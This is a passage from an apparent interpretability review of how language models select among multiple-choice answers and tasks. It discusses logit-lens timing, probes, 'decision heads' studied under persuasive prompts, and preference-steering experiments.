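Even when the prompt labels the answers Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen at first favour A, B, C or D. They switch abruptly to the right symbol at a later layer (29 in Olmo). One explanation, from Wiegreffe and colleagues, is that layer 24 encodes the answer's position in the list and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position.

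These experiments tested only the right answer. They used only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions, and changed activations only at the final token. The results show where the outcome of the choice appears, but not whether the model ever scored the wrong answers.

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the logit lens at the final token to track all four answer letters. In each of four models, the ranking of the letters settles abruptly at a nearly fixed layer. For Qwen3-4B, this is layer 25. On a set of commonsense questions, its top-ranked letter was correct 26% of the time just before that layer and 87% of the time just after it.

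They conclude that the model essentially selects its answer there. A more cautious reading is that the letter becomes readable there, because the model could have chosen earlier, at another token or in a form the logit lens can't read.

### Deciding first and binding afterwards

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found signs of an earlier choice in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained a probe on school science questions to predict whether the model would pick an answer from the activations at the line break after it. From the middle layers on, the answer with the highest probe score was usually the model's choice. In those layers, the same probe was right every time on a much easier task, in which the prompt states an object's colour and then asks for it.

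The model produces the signal for answer A at the line break after it, before reading B, C and D, so this signal is for A alone. Rejected answers also have their own signals. These signals may not be graded, though, because the probe was trained on yes-or-no labels and was not tested on whether it ranks the wrong answers sensibly.

Wong and colleagues then trained a second probe to read which of the four answers the model had selected. It succeeded as soon as the model had processed the last answer. To find out what this signal represents, they reassigned the letters but kept the answers in the same order. Suppose the second answer is right and its letter changes from B to D. The activations indicate the second answer right after the list, and D at the end of the prompt. They therefore propose that the model first selects a position in the list and later binds it to a letter.

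Patching this winner signal had a large effect on the output only at the last token before the answer. Patching it right after the list had almost no effect.

Editing the signals of the individual answers worked better. Suppose the right answer, white, is under A and grey is under B, and an altered prompt swaps them, so that B becomes the right letter. The researchers copied the first probe's reading, a single number per answer, from the original prompt into the altered one. Matching the answers by letter gives grey, now under A, the signal of a right answer and gives white that of a wrong one. If the answers are matched by content instead, each keeps its own signal.

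The table shows how far each edit restored the original letter's logit, where 0 means no effect and 1 means complete restoration.

| Model | Change to the prompt | Matched by letter | Matched by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Letters swapped | 0.87 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Answers swapped | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | Letters swapped | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answers swapped | 0.38 | 0.00 |

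Wong and colleagues take the difference between the last two columns to mean that the signal is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that white is the correct answer in both prompts, so matching by content leaves both scores nearly unchanged. The −0.28 doesn't fit this explanation very well, but the other three figures do.

On that reading, matching by letter swaps the scores of a right and a wrong answer, and the output moves in the direction expected if the model compares them. But the edit always both lowers the right answer's signal and raises the wrong one's, so it can't show that raising the wrong one alone would shift the output. The figures are also for one letter's logit, which can rise a lot without changing the model's answer.

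### Heads that read a number from each answer

If the winner signal after the list has little effect on the model's choice but the signals for the separate answers have a large effect, the model may be reading those separate signals directly at the final token. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports attention heads that do this.

The researchers wanted to know why models abandon right answers when a prompt argues for a wrong one. Llama 3 8B did so in 47% of cases. They ran each model on a persuasive prompt and replaced one attention head's output with its output from a neutral prompt. In every model, one or two *decision heads* did far more than the rest to restore the right answer. The table gives the increase in the right answer's probability, in percentage points.

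| Model | Decision heads | Increase | Next strongest head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Layer 17, head 24 | 47 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Layer 29, head 11 | 66 | 12 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Layer 18, head 19 | 36 | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | Layer 24, heads 29 and 31 together | 80 | 22 |

A decision head copies whichever answer it attends to. In Llama, replacing only the head's attention weights raised the correct answer's probability by 42 percentage points, nearly as much as replacing its whole output.

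The attention itself depends mainly on one number per answer. Sun and colleagues approximated the head's attention score for the token at position j as

$$s_j \approx c\,(u_q \cdot r_T)(u_k \cdot r_j)$$

where $r_T$ stands for the activations at the final token, $r_j$ for those at position j, $u_q$ and $u_k$ for two fitted directions, and c for a positive constant. The first bracket is the same for all the answers and was positive throughout the tests. The answer whose end has the largest value of $u_k \cdot r_j$ therefore gets the most attention. This is close to the form that a selecting head should have, with a single direction dominating its query-key matrix.

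To test whether this number controls the choice, they removed it from the decision heads' keys and then added it back at the end of one answer, repeating this for each of the four answers. If the edit had no effect, the model would pick the edited answer 25% of the time on average. In all four models, larger additions made the model pick the edited answer more often. Random vectors had a negligible effect, and so did adding the same signal to the value vectors.

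Of these studies, this one comes closest to raising a rejected answer's score, and it is fairly good evidence of an explicit comparison. Each answer has its own number, a learned head's output depends on the differences between these numbers, and the choice depends on the head. When the researchers patched the earlier layers that influence these numbers but held the decision heads' attention fixed, the output changed much less.

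These heads also probably don't just retrieve a winner that an earlier layer has marked. The end of answer A can't contain the result of a comparison with B, C and D, because the model has no access to later text at that position.

It is less certain that the number measures how good an answer is. Persuading the model of a wrong answer raises that answer's number, which would happen if the number measured how credible the model finds the answer, but also if it only marked the answer to pick. Sun and colleagues didn't report whether the second-best answer has the second-highest number. They also erased the number before adding it to one answer, so their test doesn't show whether the model switches just as a wrong answer's number passes the right one's.

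### Recalling the answer and matching it to the list

A model could also answer without weighing the options. Asked for the capital of France, it might recall "Paris" before reading the list and then find the matching option. Lieberum and colleagues speculate about a related process in Chinchilla, in which the content-gatherer heads match a compressed version of the question to the answer that resembles it.

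If the model only gives each item a yes or a no, it doesn't compare the items. If an attention head picks the closest match, it does compare them, but by how similar they are to the recalled answer. If Paris is missing from the list, the model might choose "Lyon" over "banana" only because Lyon is more similar to Paris.

The signals that Wong and colleagues found after each answer fit this account well. The number that the decision heads use also fits, since an answer could get a high number by matching what the model has recalled. The colour questions are especially uninformative here, because a model can solve them by searching the list of answers for a word from the question.

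Other questions depend less on recall. For example, a model cannot answer "Which of these cities is the largest?" until it has read the list of cities. Researchers could repeat the edits on questions like this, or delete the right answer and check whether the model's scores rank the remaining options sensibly.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It used prompts with a passage, then a question, then the answer options, and blocked the options' tokens from attending to the passage. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell by an average of 16 percentage points across four sets of questions, and from 78% to 52% on one set of reading-comprehension questions.

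The model apparently evaluates the answers partly at their own positions, since the answers' tokens shouldn't need access to the passage if the model first worked out the answer and then looked for matching words. But 52% accuracy is about twice what guessing would achieve with four answers, so the model must have another way to answer, which could be recall. The block may also have disrupted processing unrelated to evaluating answers.

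### Biases towards a letter or a place

Models often favour a particular letter or position in the list. Qwen 2.5 1.5B favours A at layer 20 and treats the four letters more evenly at layer 22. Chinchilla has attention heads that each attend mostly to one letter, whichever answer is correct.

As in Wang's simulated network of neurons, a bias like this doesn't rule out a comparison between the answers. The bias may also arise separately from the evaluation of the answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe work by Li and Gao, who greatly reduced GPT-2's bias toward A by changing a single vector in its feed-forward layers.

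Satisficing could cause a bias towards the first answer, because a model that takes the first acceptable answer would favour early ones. Shuffling the letters distinguishes this bias from a preference for the letter A, because only the preference for A moves with the letter.

Most of the questions in these circuit studies have one right answer, so they can't be used to distinguish satisficing from maximizing. A satisficer with a strict enough threshold accepts only the right answer, which is also the one a maximizer chooses. Researchers would need questions with two acceptable answers, one better than the other. If the model chooses whichever of the two comes first, it is probably satisficing, though a strong bias towards earlier options could produce the same choices.

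### Choices between tasks and payoffs

In some recent studies, models choose between options that differ in appeal rather than correctness. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and let it choose which to do. They calculated a utility for each task from many such choices, then trained a probe to predict that utility from the model's activations when it read the task alone. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87.

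The probe seems to measure more than a task's topic. It normally scored harmful tasks lower than harmless ones, but this order reversed when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. The order didn't reverse for a similar probe trained on a separate text-encoding model. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised the scores of tasks about cheese. These results are better evidence of a graded option score than those of any of the lettered-question studies.

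To test whether the score affects choices, Gilg and colleagues pushed the activations on one task's words along the probe's direction and those on the other task's words the opposite way. The chance of choosing the first task went from about 1% with the strongest push one way to about 99% with the strongest push the other way. Pushing along random directions had no effect.

Changing only one task's score produced about half as large a swing. When both tasks were harmless, lowering one task's score reliably made the model choose the other, but raising a score made little difference. Gilg and colleagues suggest this is because harmless tasks already score near the maximum.

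A threshold rule would also explain this. If both tasks are acceptable, raising one task's score changes nothing, while lowering it below the threshold leaves only the other task acceptable. The rule would also predict that raising a score worked about as well as lowering one when at least one task was harmful, since raising a score could make an unacceptable task acceptable. To distinguish the explanations, one could check whether the point at which the model switches to a rejected task depends on the other task's score.

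The model also doesn't need this direction to choose. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, 98–99% of choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction had a larger effect. The model may hold the same information in several directions, so the others suffice when one is removed. In a much larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted preferences even more accurately, but pushing the activations along its direction barely changed the choices in a test with only ten pairs.

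Gemma seems to store its choice at the marker that closes the user's turn. Copying the activations at this marker from a prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order flipped the model's choice in 57% of cases. Since the model usually prefers the same task in either order, the marker probably stores a position such as "the second task", similar to the list position that Wong and colleagues found. The copying worked mainly in layers 25 to 34, while shifting the tasks' scores worked in layers 17 to 26, so the model seems to evaluate the tasks before storing its choice.

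*The Value Axis* (2026) suggests that a score readable from a model's activations may not drive its choices. It found that training models to prefer a certain word made that word more likely to rank highest along a direction it calls the value axis. But pushing the preferred option's tokens along this axis didn't make the model choose that option more often, while pushing them along a different direction did.

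Other studies change the decision instead of an option's score. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a Qwen model had to answer from one of two documents. Shifting the model's activations in one direction near the end of the prompt raised its use of the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and shifting them the opposite way lowered it to 32.2%. This shift is like strengthening a "play B" signal in a chess network. It would work whether or not the model had scored both documents.

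Choices between sums of money would allow a more exact test. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) offers a model either a guaranteed 50 units of play money or a gamble with a 50% chance of a larger prize and otherwise nothing. It varies the prize to find the switching point, where the model takes the gamble half the time. A player who cares only about the average payoff would switch at a prize of 100. If an experimenter raised the gamble's internal score by the equivalent of 5 units, the switching point should fall to 90.

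The paper's probes were trained on which option the model chose, so pushing the model's activations along them may act on the decision directly. A probe trained to predict the size of the prize, using only trials in which the model chose the safe 50, would be closer to a score for the rejected gamble. Researchers could then repeat the push with a safe payoff of 60. If the model compares the two options, the switching point should fall from 120 to 110.
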